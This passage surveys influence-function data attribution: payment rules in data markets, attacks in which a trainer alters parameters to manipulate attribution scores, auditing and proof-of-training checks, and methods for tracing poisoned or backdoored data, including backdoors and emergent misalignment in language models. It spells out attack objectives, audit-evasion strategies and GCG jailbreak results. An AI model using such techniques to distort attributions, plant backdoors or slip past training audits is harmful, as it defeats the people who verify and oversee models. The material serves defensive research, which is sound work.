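The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, a standard rule from auction theory, avoids this by paying each seller the amount by which its participation benefits everyone else. The seller's profit then equals the total gain from its participation, which is largest when the platform knows the true costs. Fan and colleagues prove that another standard rule, the Myerson payment, is the cheapest one that makes honesty the best strategy without leaving sellers at a loss. However, they assume the platform already knows how much the data improve each buyer's model, which is what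 a dishonest provider would try to distort.

### What carries over to influence functions

Influence scores are computed for each training example, regardless of which account submitted it. A provider's total score therefore stays the same when it splits a fixed dataset among several accounts. At the optimum, the gradients of the training examples sum to zero, so their influence scores on any quantity also sum to zero. A market therefore cannot divide a budget by paying each provider its score. It needs a further rule to turn scores into payments, and under that rule, splitting the dataset may change what the provider is paid.

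Suppose a buyer pays each data provider for the total score of its examples if that total is positive, and charges nothing if it is negative. A provider whose two examples score 5 and −3 receives payment for 2. If it submits the examples under separate names, it receives payment for 5. The provider gains by splitting even if the scores are exactly right.

A top-k rule that counts examples could reward copying, though not splitting identities. Adding one example to a large dataset usually changes the model very little, so a copy of a paid example will probably also rank in the top k and be paid.

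Copying can also increase a contributor's earnings when payments are proportional to the scores. In the earlier market for the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the person who supplied the 1 earns 3/12 of the money, or 25%. If that person submits the number twice, the average falls to 3.5 and the two copies together earn 5/14, or 36%. Retraining would again give the same payments, so a more accurate estimator would not prevent this, and the payment rule needs its own security argument.

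The proofs for Shapley-type values provide only part of that argument. Lee and colleagues' uniqueness theorem requires the values to add up to the value of the full model, but influence scores do not add up this way. Their paper discusses influence functions only to show that some models meet the stability condition for their fast algorithm.

The exact guarantee in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* should carry over to influence functions if the developer trains only on the representatives, because the same training data would produce the same influence scores. The bound for imperfect detection is harder to transfer because it requires a limit on the estimator's error for data the attacker has chosen, and the paper does not provide one for these estimators.

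Zheng and colleagues' proof applies to values calculated by retraining on subsets. Influence functions do not need this retraining, but a federated server would still have to rely on gradients from its clients, and the proof does not cover false gradients. Influence functions are usually applied to non-Bayesian models trained by minimising a loss, which Sim and colleagues leave to future work.

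## Model trainers who choose the scores

A data provider can tamper only with its own contributions, but a trainer chooses the model's parameters and can therefore change every example's influence score at once. The dishonest trainer in Yadav and colleagues' work changes the scores by substituting a model of similar accuracy, while nothing else is tampered with.

The results below come from Yadav and colleagues' preprint, last revised in October 2024. *Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2026), the AISTATS conference version, describes attacks on the same kinds of model and puts more emphasis on how small the model changes are.

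### Why equally accurate models give different scores

A trainer can change the influence scores by misreporting the model's parameter. For the model that finds the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the correct parameter is 4, and the numbers' influence scores on the average are 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and −1.2. If the trainer reports 5 instead, the scores become 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and −1. Under a rule that pays in proportion to the size of each score, the person who supplied the 4 now earns about 7% of the money instead of nothing, while the share of the person who supplied the 10 falls from 50% to 33%.

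An error of 1 would be easy to notice in such a simple model. In a model with many parameters, the trainer can look for directions that the data barely constrain. Near the optimum, moving the parameters a distance δ in a direction with curvature μ raises the training loss by about μδ²/2. If the curvature is 100 times smaller, the trainer can move the parameters ten times as far for the same increase in loss.

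*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) uses the term "Rashomon set" for all the models of a given type that perform about as well as the best one. It notes that researchers have proved, in specific cases, that noisy data tend to allow many such models. Yadav and colleagues suggest that their attacks work because many good models exist, and models that behave very similarly can have different influential examples.

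### Searching for a model with the right scores

Suppose the trainer colludes with a seller to make one training example, the target, look like the most valuable. Let s_θ(z) be the influence score of example z on the total test loss, for a model with parameters θ. The trainer looks for the θ that minimises

(average of s_θ(z) over the examples that outrank the target) − s_θ(target), with ‖θ − θ̂‖ ≤ C.

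This raises the target's score and lowers the scores of all the examples still above it. The limit C keeps the parameters close to the honestly trained ones, θ̂. That usually keeps accuracy similar but does not guarantee it, so Yadav and colleagues measured accuracy separately.

The sign of the scores in their paper is confusing. Their formula measures how giving an example more weight changes the test loss, so an example with a high score raises the loss, yet they describe the highest-scoring examples as the most valuable. The same search works with either sign, but its success rate could differ between the top and bottom of the ranking.

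The main obstacle was computational. Each score contains the inverse Hessian, which changes with the parameters, and the largest classifier in their experiments had about 206,000 parameters. Its Hessian would have more than 42 billion entries. Koh and Liang's approach avoids constructing the Hessian when someone calculates scores, but an attacker who uses gradient descent must also differentiate those scores with respect to the parameters. Yadav and colleagues do this in three steps:

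1. Calculate the current scores and how much the objective changes with each one. For the purpose of taking one step, the objective is then a weighted sum of scores, which has the form aᵀH⁻¹b. Here a is the sum of the test gradients and b is a weighted sum of the training gradients.
2. Solve approximately for u = H⁻¹a and v = H⁻¹b.
3. Hold u and v fixed, and differentiate aᵀv + uᵀb − uᵀHv.

The last expression has the right derivative because a small change dH in the Hessian changes its inverse by −H⁻¹(dH)H⁻¹. The expression contains no inverse, and standard software can differentiate a Hessian multiplied by a vector without building the whole matrix. For a model with 5,000 parameters, using this expression reduced the memory for one step from 8 GB to 1.7 GB. The largest classifier, which had been too big for a 12 GB graphics card, needed 7 GB.

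### How often the trainer succeeded

Yadav and colleagues tested the attack on three image collections: CIFAR-10, Oxford-IIIT Pet (cat and dog breeds) and Caltech-101 (many kinds of objects). They passed each image through ResNet-50, a pretrained network, and trained a linear classifier on the 2,048 features it produced. They used half the test images to calculate influence scores during the attack and kept the other half to measure accuracy.

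For each dataset, they picked 50 training images at random from outside the top k and searched for a separate model to promote each one. Every search began from five random points near the honest model. The reported rates are the best across several values of C.

| | CIFAR-10 | Oxford-IIIT Pet | Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 50,000 | 3,680 | 6,941 |
| Accuracy of the honest model | 89.8% | 92.2% | 94.9% |
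| Targets moved to first place, accuracy loss of at most 3 points | 64% | 88% | 74% |
| Targets moved to first place, any accuracy loss | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| Accuracy loss at that higher rate | 5.7 points | 5.4 points | 3.8 points |
| Targets moved into the top 300, accuracy loss of at most 3 points | 76% | 88% | 74% |

On two of the datasets, the success rate was the same for reaching first place as for reaching the top 300, which suggests that targets that reached the top 300 usually reached first place. One of the figures cannot be exact, since 85% of 50 is 42.5.

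The trainer's objective affected the success rate. When the trainer only tried to raise the target's own score, the success rates for reaching the top ten within the 3-point limit were 44%, 64% and 52%, compared with 64%, 88% and 74% for the full method.

A simpler attack, which trained the model on the target more often, never moved a target into first place. It could get every target on the Pet dataset into the top 300, but only by reducing accuracy by 87.3 points. With an accuracy loss of at most 3 points, it succeeded for 10% of targets on that dataset, 8% on Caltech-101 and none on CIFAR-10. One likely reason the attack is weak is that the model learns to fit the target, which shrinks the target's score.

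The 3-point limit is generous, since on Caltech-101 it allows the substitute to make nearly 60% more errors than the honest model. Someone with both models could see the difference, but an auditor would normally have only the substitute, and 92% accuracy would not look suspicious.

The success rates above are for one target at a time. A seller would rather promote many examples with a single model, so Yadav and colleagues also tried sets of targets. Success was higher for larger sets and fell as k increased. They define success as the fraction of targets that reach the top k, but for a given model that fraction cannot fall as k grows. The fall makes more sense if they measured the fraction of top-k places that the targets filled, which is also closer to a seller's share of the compensation.

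In the main experiment, the trainer knew which test images the scores would depend on. When Yadav and colleagues calculated the scores with the half of the test set that the trainer had not seen, the targets ranked lower, though they were more likely to stay in the top k when k was large. A buyer could make the attack harder by choosing the test set after the trainer hands over the model, but this would give less protection if the buyer pays for many examples.

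The easiest targets to promote were those that originally ranked near either end, because their scores were the most sensitive to changes in the parameters. An example near the bottom of the ranking can therefore be easier to move to the top than one in the middle. By contrast, if a logistic regression already fits an example with 99% confidence, the residual is small and changes slowly, so a slightly different model gives the example almost the same score.

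### Examples that no model can promote

Yadav and colleagues proved that some examples can never reach the top k, however much the trainer changes the parameters. The reason is visible in the formula for logistic regression, where the influence score of training example i on the loss for test example q is

(pᵢ − yᵢ)(p_q − y_q) xᵢᵀH⁻¹x_q.

A predicted probability always lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the labels alone determine the signs of the first two factors. The trainer can change the size of these factors but not their signs. To turn a negative score positive, the trainer has to change the sign of xᵢᵀH⁻¹x_q through the Hessian.

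The proof constructs a dataset where this is impossible. There is one test example, with the input (1, 0, …, 0) and the label 1. The training data contain k copies of it, as well as a target with the input (−1, 0, …, 0) and the same label. Each of the other training inputs lies along a different axis. The Hessian is then diagonal for every choice of parameters, so the copies always have positive scores and the target always has a negative one. (Because of their sign convention, Yadav and colleagues swap the roles of the target and the copies.)

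The theorem shows that such datasets exist but doesn't show that they are common. Features from a real network usually overlap, which gives the trainer more ways to change the sign. The targets that Yadav and colleagues failed to promote may have been impossible to promote, but the objective has many local minima, so the search could also have missed a suitable model.

### Making a later model less fair

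A trainer who wants to distort the scores without favouring a particular example can use a much simpler attack, which multiplies all the honest model's parameters by a positive constant λ. Yadav and colleagues tried this on Peizhao Li and Hongfu Liu's method for making models fairer. The method calculates influence scores on a base model and uses them to find weights for the training examples that are predicted to close the fairness gap without raising the loss. It then trains a new model on the weighted data.

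A logistic regression predicts the label 1 when θᵀx is positive. Multiplying θ by a positive λ does not change the sign of θᵀx, so the scaled model predicts the same labels with the same accuracy, but its probabilities change. If θᵀx is 1, the original model gives label 1 a probability of 0.73. With λ = 5 the probability becomes 0.993, and with λ = 0.1 it becomes 0.525.

Scaling by λ also changes how much examples count relative to each other. If two correctly classified examples have label 1 and θᵀx values of 1 and 3, the first one's residual is 5.7 times as large as the second's. Scaling by 3 raises this ratio to about 384, and scaling by 0.1 lowers it to about 1.1. A large λ therefore concentrates influence on examples that the model gets wrong or barely gets right, while a small λ makes the residuals nearly equal in size.

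The experiments used three standard fairness datasets: Adult (predicting income), COMPAS (predicting whether a defendant will be rearrested) and German Credit (predicting credit risk). Yadav and colleagues measured the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions. They compared groups by gender in Adult, by race in COMPAS and by age in German Credit.

The attack increased the gap in the final models by up to 16% (presumably percentage points, since the gap is a difference between two rates). The final models were about as accurate as those trained without the attack.

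The gap did not rise smoothly with λ, but a trainer can try several values and keep the one that gives the largest gap. The German Credit results are less precise because the test set has only 200 people. Changing one prediction in the smaller age group moves the gap by at least one percentage point.

An auditor who checks the model's probabilities as well as its accuracy could detect a large λ. If the unscaled model is well calibrated, about 73% of the people it assigns a probability of 0.73 will have the predicted label. The scaled model would assign the same people a probability of 0.99. A λ close to 1 would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary overconfidence.

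### Checking for invented scores

The rank check needs the model's parameters and permission to submit test examples, but not the training data. If G is the matrix whose columns are the training gradients, the honest scores for a test example q are ∇L(q, θ)ᵀC, where C = H⁻¹G. The matrix C is the same for every test example, so an auditor can check the scores for consistency:

1. Submit d test examples with linearly independent gradients, where d is the number of parameters, and solve for C.
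2. Submit more test examples, use C to predict their scores, and look for mismatches.

With two classes, d is the number of input features. With more classes, it is roughly the number of features multiplied by the number of classes, so the auditor would need about 76,000 test examples to complete the first step for the Pet classifier. If the calculator uses a randomised approximation of H⁻¹, even honestly computed scores will not match exactly, so the auditor has to allow some tolerance.

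The check tests only whether the scores depend linearly on the test gradient. Someone who made up a matrix C and used it every time would pass, just as a substituted model does, even if C had nothing to do with the training data.

### Checking that training reached an optimum

Influence functions assume that the model is at an optimum, so Yadav and colleagues suggest checking that it is at least at a local minimum. An auditor needs the parameters, the training data and the exact loss, including any penalty on large parameters. The auditor can then add up the gradients in one pass through the data and see whether the total is close to zero. In the averaging example, the total is 0 at the honest value of 4, but 5 at the trainer's value of 5. A full check would also confirm that the loss curves upward in every direction.

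An auditor with the scores of all the training examples can run a similar test without the data. The scores for a quantity f add up to ∇fᵀH⁻¹ times the total gradient, which estimates how far f is from its value at the optimum. When the trainer reports 5, the scores add up to 1, which is exactly how much 5 overstates the average. If the loss includes a penalty, the calculator has to report its contribution as if the penalty were another training example. The test only works if the scores are genuine, because anyone inventing scores could make them add up to zero.

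When the loss has a single minimum, the trainer has little room to cheat. If the total gradient has norm at most τ and the loss has curvature of at least μ in every direction, the parameters must be within τ/μ of the optimum. The scaled fairness models would exceed this gradient limit if τ were small enough, because each had a penalty that gave it a single optimum.

The auditor cannot set τ to zero, because honest training also stops slightly short of the optimum. If μ is very small, even a strict limit on the gradient leaves the trainer a lot of freedom. Without a penalty, the loss may have no minimum. If a linear classifier can separate the training classes perfectly, increasing all its weights keeps reducing the cross-entropy loss, so even an honest trainer has to choose where to stop. With 2,048 features and only 3,680 images, the Pet dataset may well be separable.

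The trainer might also choose a penalty that produces the scores it wants, since each penalty leads to a different optimum. The auditor should therefore require the trainer to fix the loss in advance. Yadav and colleagues did not test the optimality check against an adaptive attacker, who could search for the desired scores while keeping the total gradient small.

### Different optima in a neural network

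A neural network can have many optima, some of which make the same predictions. The earlier training examples A and B have the input (1,0) and targets of 1.4 and 0.6, while C and D have the input (0,1) and targets of 1.2 and 0.8. Suppose a network passes each input feature through its own hidden unit, which multiplies it by an incoming weight and then by an outgoing weight. Only the product of a unit's two weights affects the predictions, and the best fit has a product of 1 for each unit.

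An honest trainer might end up with all four weights equal to 1. A dishonest trainer could instead use 4 and 1/4 in the unit that handles C and D. The predictions would be the same for every input, and the total gradient would still be zero.

However, the influence scores on the prediction at (1,1) would be different if the calculator used damping. With a damping constant of 10, an example with residual r has the score r·m/(2m + 10), where m is the sum of the squares of its unit's two weights. A's score is −0.057 in both models. C's score goes from −0.029 to −0.076 because m for its unit rises from 2 to about 16. C now ranks above A.

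The effect disappears as the damping constant approaches zero, but neural networks usually need damping. Weight decay would rule out this trick, since it penalises weights of 4 and 1/4 more than two weights of 1. But the network could still have other optima that are about equally accurate and give different scores, and the auditor would have no reason to reject one that favours the trainer's partner. To rule that out, the auditor would need evidence of how the trainer reached the model.

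### Proving the training run

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) presents Kaizen, a system for proving that a model was trained correctly by gradient descent on a particular dataset, without revealing the model or the data. The trainer first publishes commitments, which are short codes that fix the data and the model without revealing them. The verifier needs only those commitments, the declared training procedure and the proof. A trainer could not produce a valid proof for a model altered after training.

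These proofs take a lot of computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, explains that training is much harder to prove than a single prediction because it runs for a long time, often involves randomness, and must track a changing state.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes the existing systems as early prototypes. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that Kaizen needs about 15 minutes to prove one training iteration of VGG-11, a fairly small network by current standards. At that rate, 1,000 iterations would take more than ten days. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang dispute the judgement in recent policy analyses that such proofs are promising but impractical for the largest models.

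Proving only fine-tuning reduces the work. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof for methods that update a small part of a language model. Within small rounding tolerances, a valid proof rules out swapped training examples, skipped or reordered updates, and altered hyperparameters.

In Liang and colleagues' system, the trainer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the trainer proves the model's loss on that text. The trainer does not have to prove how the model was trained. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. This would not expose Yadav and colleagues' trainer, whose substitute performs about as well as the honest model. But a trainer who has to commit to a model before learning the test set cannot tailor the scores to that set.

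If a model has a single optimum, the trainer could prove that the total gradient over the committed data is close to zero instead of proving the full training run. A neural network has many optima, and the one it reaches depends on its training history, so the trainer would have to prove the full run.

Even a proof of the full training run doesn't show where the data came from. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), which also relies on committed training data, excludes attacks in which the provider forges the dataset. It leaves the data's authenticity to trusted sources, external authentication or further proofs. In a data market, sellers would need a way to confirm that the commitment contains their examples, unaltered and under the right names.

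### Rechecking individual training steps

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, propose a cheaper check for language models, called Proof-of-Training-Steps. They designed it to detect backdoors, but it could also expose a trainer who departs from the declared procedure to change influence scores. The auditor needs the model from before the step, the exact batch of data, the training settings and the same hardware as the trainer. Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, this reveals the data and the model to the auditor. The check works as follows:

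1. The trainer performs one training step and hands over the new parameters.
2. The auditor repeats the step but updates only the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into predictions of the next word, and perhaps a few layers before it.
3. The auditor measures the distance between the two versions of those layers and rejects the step if it exceeds a threshold based on the variation between honest runs.

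Seddik and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning four models with between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. When the trainer secretly poisoned 10% of a batch, the distance rose noticeably for most of the models, even when the auditor checked only the final layer. For Llama-3.2-1B, checking the final layer detected poisoning only at a rate of 50%, but checking more layers detected lower rates. The check was sometimes three times as fast as the training step. It also detected trainers who secretly ran up to three extra poisoned steps.

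These trainers did not try to keep their changes out of the layers that the auditor checked. A trainer who knows which layers those are could update them honestly and then alter the earlier ones. The auditor would find no difference, and the next check would start from the altered model. Influence scores depend on the whole network, so changes to the earlier layers alone could distort the scores. The auditor could prevent this by checking every layer, but that would take about as much computation as repeating the training step.

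A trainer could also make a small change in the same direction at every step, keeping each one below the threshold. Each check starts from the trainer's latest model, so the changes would accumulate. Checking several steps together might reveal the drift, but Seddik and colleagues found that detection became less reliable over longer sequences, because errors build up when the auditor leaves the earlier layers frozen. They also note that the method is poorly suited to LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that does not adjust the layers they check. They have not tested it on pretraining or larger models.

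### Choosing among honest runs

A trainer can pass all these checks by training honestly many times and handing over the model with the most favourable scores, because every step of the chosen run is genuine. In neural networks, the scores depend on the random seed and the order of the data, as Panda and colleagues found when they swapped two training images. If an honest run has a one in ten chance of putting the target in the top k, a trainer who tries 20 seeds has an 88% chance of finding at least one that does.

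To prevent this, the trainer would have to commit to the data and hyperparameters first, then take the seed from a public source that nobody controls, such as a lottery draw. The seed would also have to determine the order of the data. A trainer could still search beforehand for hyperparameters that favour the target with most seeds, so the buyer or an independent party would need to choose the hyperparameters.

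## Tracing poisoned data when the poisoner expects to be traced

An honest trainer can use influence scores to find out why a model misbehaves. Suppose a company's spam filter blocks an ordinary email from a customer, and the company suspects that someone has poisoned the training data. An investigator could look for the cause in four steps:

1. Take the blocked email and the wrong label that the model gave it, "spam".
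2. Estimate how much removing each training example would raise the loss on the email with that label. A high score means that the example supported the wrong answer.
3. Sort the training examples by score and inspect the ones at the top.
4. Delete the suspicious examples, retrain, and check whether the model still blocks the email.

The search succeeds only if the poison ranks near the top. Researchers measure this with recall, the share of poisoned examples that the investigator flags, and precision, the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, combines the two over all cutoffs. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the fraction of the data that is poisoned.

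### Why the poison may not reach the top

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested several attribution methods on a case they made unrealistically easy. They trained networks to tell frogs from aeroplanes using 10,000 photographs, and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane". Networks trained without the zeros assigned new zeros to the two classes almost at random, while networks trained with them classified every new zero as an aeroplane. The planted zeros were clearly responsible, but none of the methods consistently ranked them among the five most influential examples, and influence functions ranked photographs of frogs first.

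The networks had learned the zeros so well that the zeros' losses were often several orders of magnitude smaller than the photographs' losses, and their gradients were correspondingly small. In logistic regression, the size of an example's residual is 1 − e^(−loss), which is 0.39 for a loss of 0.5 and 0.001 for a loss of 0.001. All else being equal, a photograph that the model finds difficult would score almost 400 times as high as a well-learned zero, even if it had nothing to do with zeros. Hammoudeh and Lowd prove that, for many other loss functions, a lower loss also means a smaller gradient with respect to the model's output, as long as the model has a single output.

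Splitting the poison across several points hides it further. In the earlier example of a line through the origin, if ten identical points replace the extreme one and together supply the same curvature, removing one of them raises the slope by only 0.0099, while removing one of the nine honest points lowers it by 0.0101. Each planted point therefore has a smaller true effect than any honest one. In such a small dataset, the sign of the effect still identifies the planted points. Among tens of thousands of examples, some honest ones will also happen to support the wrong answer, and they can outrank the poison.

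Poisoned examples may also resemble clean ones. A clean-label attack makes small changes to training images but keeps their correct labels, so a person who inspects the top of the ranking sees nothing wrong. The poisoned images can also have gradients similar to those of many clean images from the same class, which makes the two hard to separate with any gradient-based score.

### Removing the penalty for a good fit

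Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy, published in 2022, is to replace every gradient with a vector of length 1 that points in the same direction. They call this renormalisation. Their most effective version, gradient aggregated similarity or GAS, applies it to the checkpoint version of TracIn:

GAS(zᵢ, q) = Σₜ (ηₜ/b) · cos(∇L(zᵢ, θₜ), ∇L(q, θₜ)).

Here θₜ is the model at a saved checkpoint, ηₜ is the learning rate at that point and b is the batch size. A training example gets a high score if its gradient repeatedly points in the same direction as the test example's, no matter how well the model already fits that training example. Including checkpoints from the whole training run helps because the early ones were saved while the model was still learning the poison.

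One layer can still dominate the comparison, so a second version, GAS-L, normalises each layer separately. In a backdoored network, the first and last layers held only 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half the length of the target's gradient. In the experiment with handwritten zeros, renormalisation raised the AUPRC of existing methods by up to 25 times.

The investigator may not know which of the model's outputs are wrong. Hammoudeh and Lowd's full defence, called FIT, looks for them too:

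1. Calculate the GAS score of every training example for each test example that might be a target.
2. For each test example, subtract the median score and divide by a measure of spread that outliers cannot easily distort.
3. Rank the test examples by their κth largest standardised score, where κ is a small number. One unusual training example cannot push a test example up this list, but a group of more than κ can.
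4. Take the test example at the top, delete the training examples whose standardised scores exceed a cutoff, retrain and score again. Stop when the model changes its answer.

They tested FIT on two backdoor attacks and two attacks that target a single unmodified input. The text attack hid 50 poisoned sentences among about 67,000 film-review excerpts. The table gives the results for GAS when the investigator starts from a known target.

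| Attack | Success before clean-up | Poison deleted | Clean data deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 99.8% | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Image backdoor | 90.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% |
| Text, single target | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Images, single target | 77.9% | 65.1% | 0.02% |

Test accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. The attack's success on the target always falls to zero because the procedure deletes data until it does, so the results for other inputs with the same backdoor are more informative. After a clean-up based on one target, the attack's success on those inputs fell from 100% to 4.7% for speech and from 90.5% to 11.9% for images.

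FIT can also find the targets. Its ranking of test examples was nearly perfect for the two backdoors and the text attack. For the single-target image attack, its AUPRC was above 0.8, which means the true target usually ranked first.

An attacker could try to plant data that makes FIT delete too much. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest capping how much the procedure may remove before a person investigates.

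### Scores that collapse when the input changes

Another approach keeps the ordinary influence scores and watches how they respond to changes in the test input. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, start from one input that the model is known to get wrong because of the poison. Their method works as follows:

1. Calculate every training example's influence on the model's wrong answer, using EK-FAC.
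2. Replace the wrong label with a random one, and flip, blur, rotate or otherwise alter the image.
3. Calculate the scores again and subtract the old ones.
4. Repeat with several labels and alterations.
5. Flag a training example if its score falls by more than a threshold in nearly every repetition.

The expected drop in a poisoned example's score is what Li and colleagues call influence collapse. (The formula they print has the opposite sign, which would turn these drops into rises, but their description matches the convention used here.)

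The effect of the new label is easiest to see if the image stays the same. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the loss for label y is log Σₖ exp(zₖ) − z_y, where zₖ is the model's raw output for class k. If w is the wrong label and r is its random replacement, then

L(r) − L(w) = z_w − z_r.

The change in a training example's score is therefore its estimated effect on the wrong label's lead over the replacement. Removing a poisoned example would shrink that lead, so the change is negative. A clean example may support the wrong label against one alternative but is less likely to do so against all of them, so it helps to repeat the test with different replacements. The original score weights the alternatives by the model's probabilities for them, so it can depend mostly on the runner-up. With two classes there is only one alternative, and changing the label alone would not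 change the ranking.

Li and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They poisoned between 0.25% and 1% of the 50,000 training images with one of three attacks:

- BadNet adds a small patch to the corner of some images and changes their labels.
- The frequency trigger spreads a faint pattern over the whole image and also changes the label.
- Witches' Brew is a clean-label attack aimed at a single test image.

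| Dataset and attack | EK-FAC: recall | EK-FAC: precision | Δ-Influence: recall | Δ-Influence: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNet | 67.1% | 2.8% | 99.1% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-10, frequency trigger | 100% | 2.9% | 100% | 13.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 17.4% | 0.8% | 19.4% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-100, BadNet | 70.0% | 3.2% | 96.9% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-100, frequency trigger | 96.8% | 0.9% | 100% | 2.9% |
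| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 47.2% | 0.4% | 62.4% | 2.1% |

Retraining without the images that Δ-Influence flagged brought the attack's success rate below 5% in all six cases. Using plain EK-FAC scores to flag images did so in three. To catch every image with the frequency trigger in CIFAR-10, EK-FAC had to flag about 17,000 images, a third of the training set, compared with about 3,800 for Δ-Influence. Against Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, EK-FAC did worse than chance, as only 0.8% of the images it flagged were poisoned, compared with 1% of all images.

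Both kinds of alteration contributed. For BadNet on CIFAR-10, altering only the label found almost as much of the poison as altering both the label and the image, but precision fell to 4.0%. Altering only the image found 68.9% of the poison.

The gap between the methods was smaller on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. EK-FAC also removed all three attacks there, but it deleted more clean data than Δ-Influence. When the BadNet clean-up used one affected image, test accuracy was 68.7% with EK-FAC and 79.7% with Δ-Influence. With ten affected images, it was 75.8% and 79.9% respectively.

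Even with Δ-Influence, the better method, more than four-fifths of the flagged images were clean in five of the six CIFAR cases. Deleting them lowers accuracy only slightly when a developer has plenty of similar photographs, but the flags would be poor grounds for accusing a data supplier. Li and colleagues also used a small validation set to choose thresholds that balanced detection against false alarms, and an investigator facing an unfamiliar attack may not have such a set.

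### Backdoors in language models

Language models add another difficulty, because the size of a training example's gradient depends on the length of its response. Short responses tend to have larger gradients, since the loss averages over fewer words. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, propose comparing what happens inside the model instead of the gradients of its parameters. Their method, RepT, builds a signature for each example from two vectors, both taken from one layer:

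- the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, just before it starts to respond
- the gradient of the loss with respect to the internal state at the first token of the response, which gives the direction in which the state would have to change to make the response more likely.

A training example's score is the cosine similarity between its signature and that of the bad output.

They compared RepT with six existing methods on three open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters. For the backdoor test, they fine-tuned each model on 5,000 instructions and poisoned 5% of them by adding a fixed trigger and changing the sentiment of the response. In a second test, 250 of 5,000 examples were openly harmful. In a third, 100 of 1,000 examples gave the wrong chemical symbol for silver. The table shows the range of AUPRC across the three models. LESS is the variant of TracIn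 that Panda and colleagues used in their comparison.

| Method | Backdoor | Harmful examples | Wrong symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.04–0.06 | 0.09–0.22 | 0.52–0.66 |
| LESS | 0.05–0.11 | 0.59–0.73 | 0.25–0.33 |
| RepT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Random ranking (approximate) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

None of the methods based on parameter gradients scored above 0.113 on the backdoor, and several did no better than chance. Li and colleagues attribute this to how closely the poisoned examples resembled the clean ones. The same methods did much better at finding factual errors, so a good result on one kind of bad data is weak evidence that a method will work on another. RepT was also faster, taking 0.37 hours on Llama-2-7B, while influence functions took about 20.

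RepT's perfect score is probably due in part to the design of the test. Every poisoned prompt began with the same trigger, and so did the test prompts that activated the backdoor. If the model's internal state records that the trigger was present, matching signatures finds the other prompts that contain it. This helps an investigator find similar examples, but it does not estimate the effect of removing them. The results also do not show how RepT would rank poison with varied triggers, or poison designed with RepT in mind.

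### Harmful effects without a poisoner

Fine-tuning data can make a model less safe even if nobody intended it to. In emergent misalignment, for instance, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also starts to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) asked whether they could use gradients to trace the harmful answers to the code.

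They took two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code and collected the models' clearly harmful answers to ordinary questions. They then compared the gradients of those answers with the gradients of 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. The AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one, was 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model (chance is 0.5). The link exists in both models, but in the Qwen model it is too weak to identify individual examples reliably.

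Their method, SimpleLoRIF, makes this comparison practical for large datasets by leaving out the Hessian, using only the last four blocks of the network and compressing each gradient. On eight high-end GPUs, it processed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour. Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of known unsafe responses and trained three small models on the rest.

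They then attacked the models with GCG, which searches for a string of text that makes a model comply with a harmful request. The attack's success rate fell from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. When a language model instead read the examples and chose which 20% to remove, the rates were 47.3%, 39% and 46%. Gradients therefore captured something that was not apparent from the text. Performance on most other tasks stayed about the same.

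Reddy and colleagues point out that this data resembles clean-label poison in its effects, and suggest using SimpleLoRIF to trace deliberate attacks. Their result is evidence that gradients can be used to find harmful data that looks harmless. However, no adversary shaped the data in their experiments, so they did not test whether the method works when someone deliberately conceals the poison.

### Filtering before training

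*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is designed to remove poisoned data before training. It has no bad output to trace and calculates no influence scores, but it is based on reasoning about influence. A small set of poisoned examples can change a large model only if the examples reinforce one another, and that coordination may leave patterns in the data.

TraceGuard looks for these patterns in collections of images paired with text. It uses existing image and text encoders to measure six features of each pair. Some compare the pair's neighbours among the images with its neighbours among the texts, which can reveal an image whose text describes something else. Others show how often a phrase recurs and whether deleting it makes the text fit the image's neighbours better. The system ranks the pairs by different combinations of these features, looks for pairs near the top of several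 of these rankings, and uses the data to determine how many to remove.

Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones. The next-best filter removed 46.9% of the poisoned pairs and 23.0% of the clean ones. In 13 of the 19 cases, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time after training on the data TraceGuard had filtered, although one of those 13 attacks had hardly worked even without filtering.

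### Attackers who know the defence

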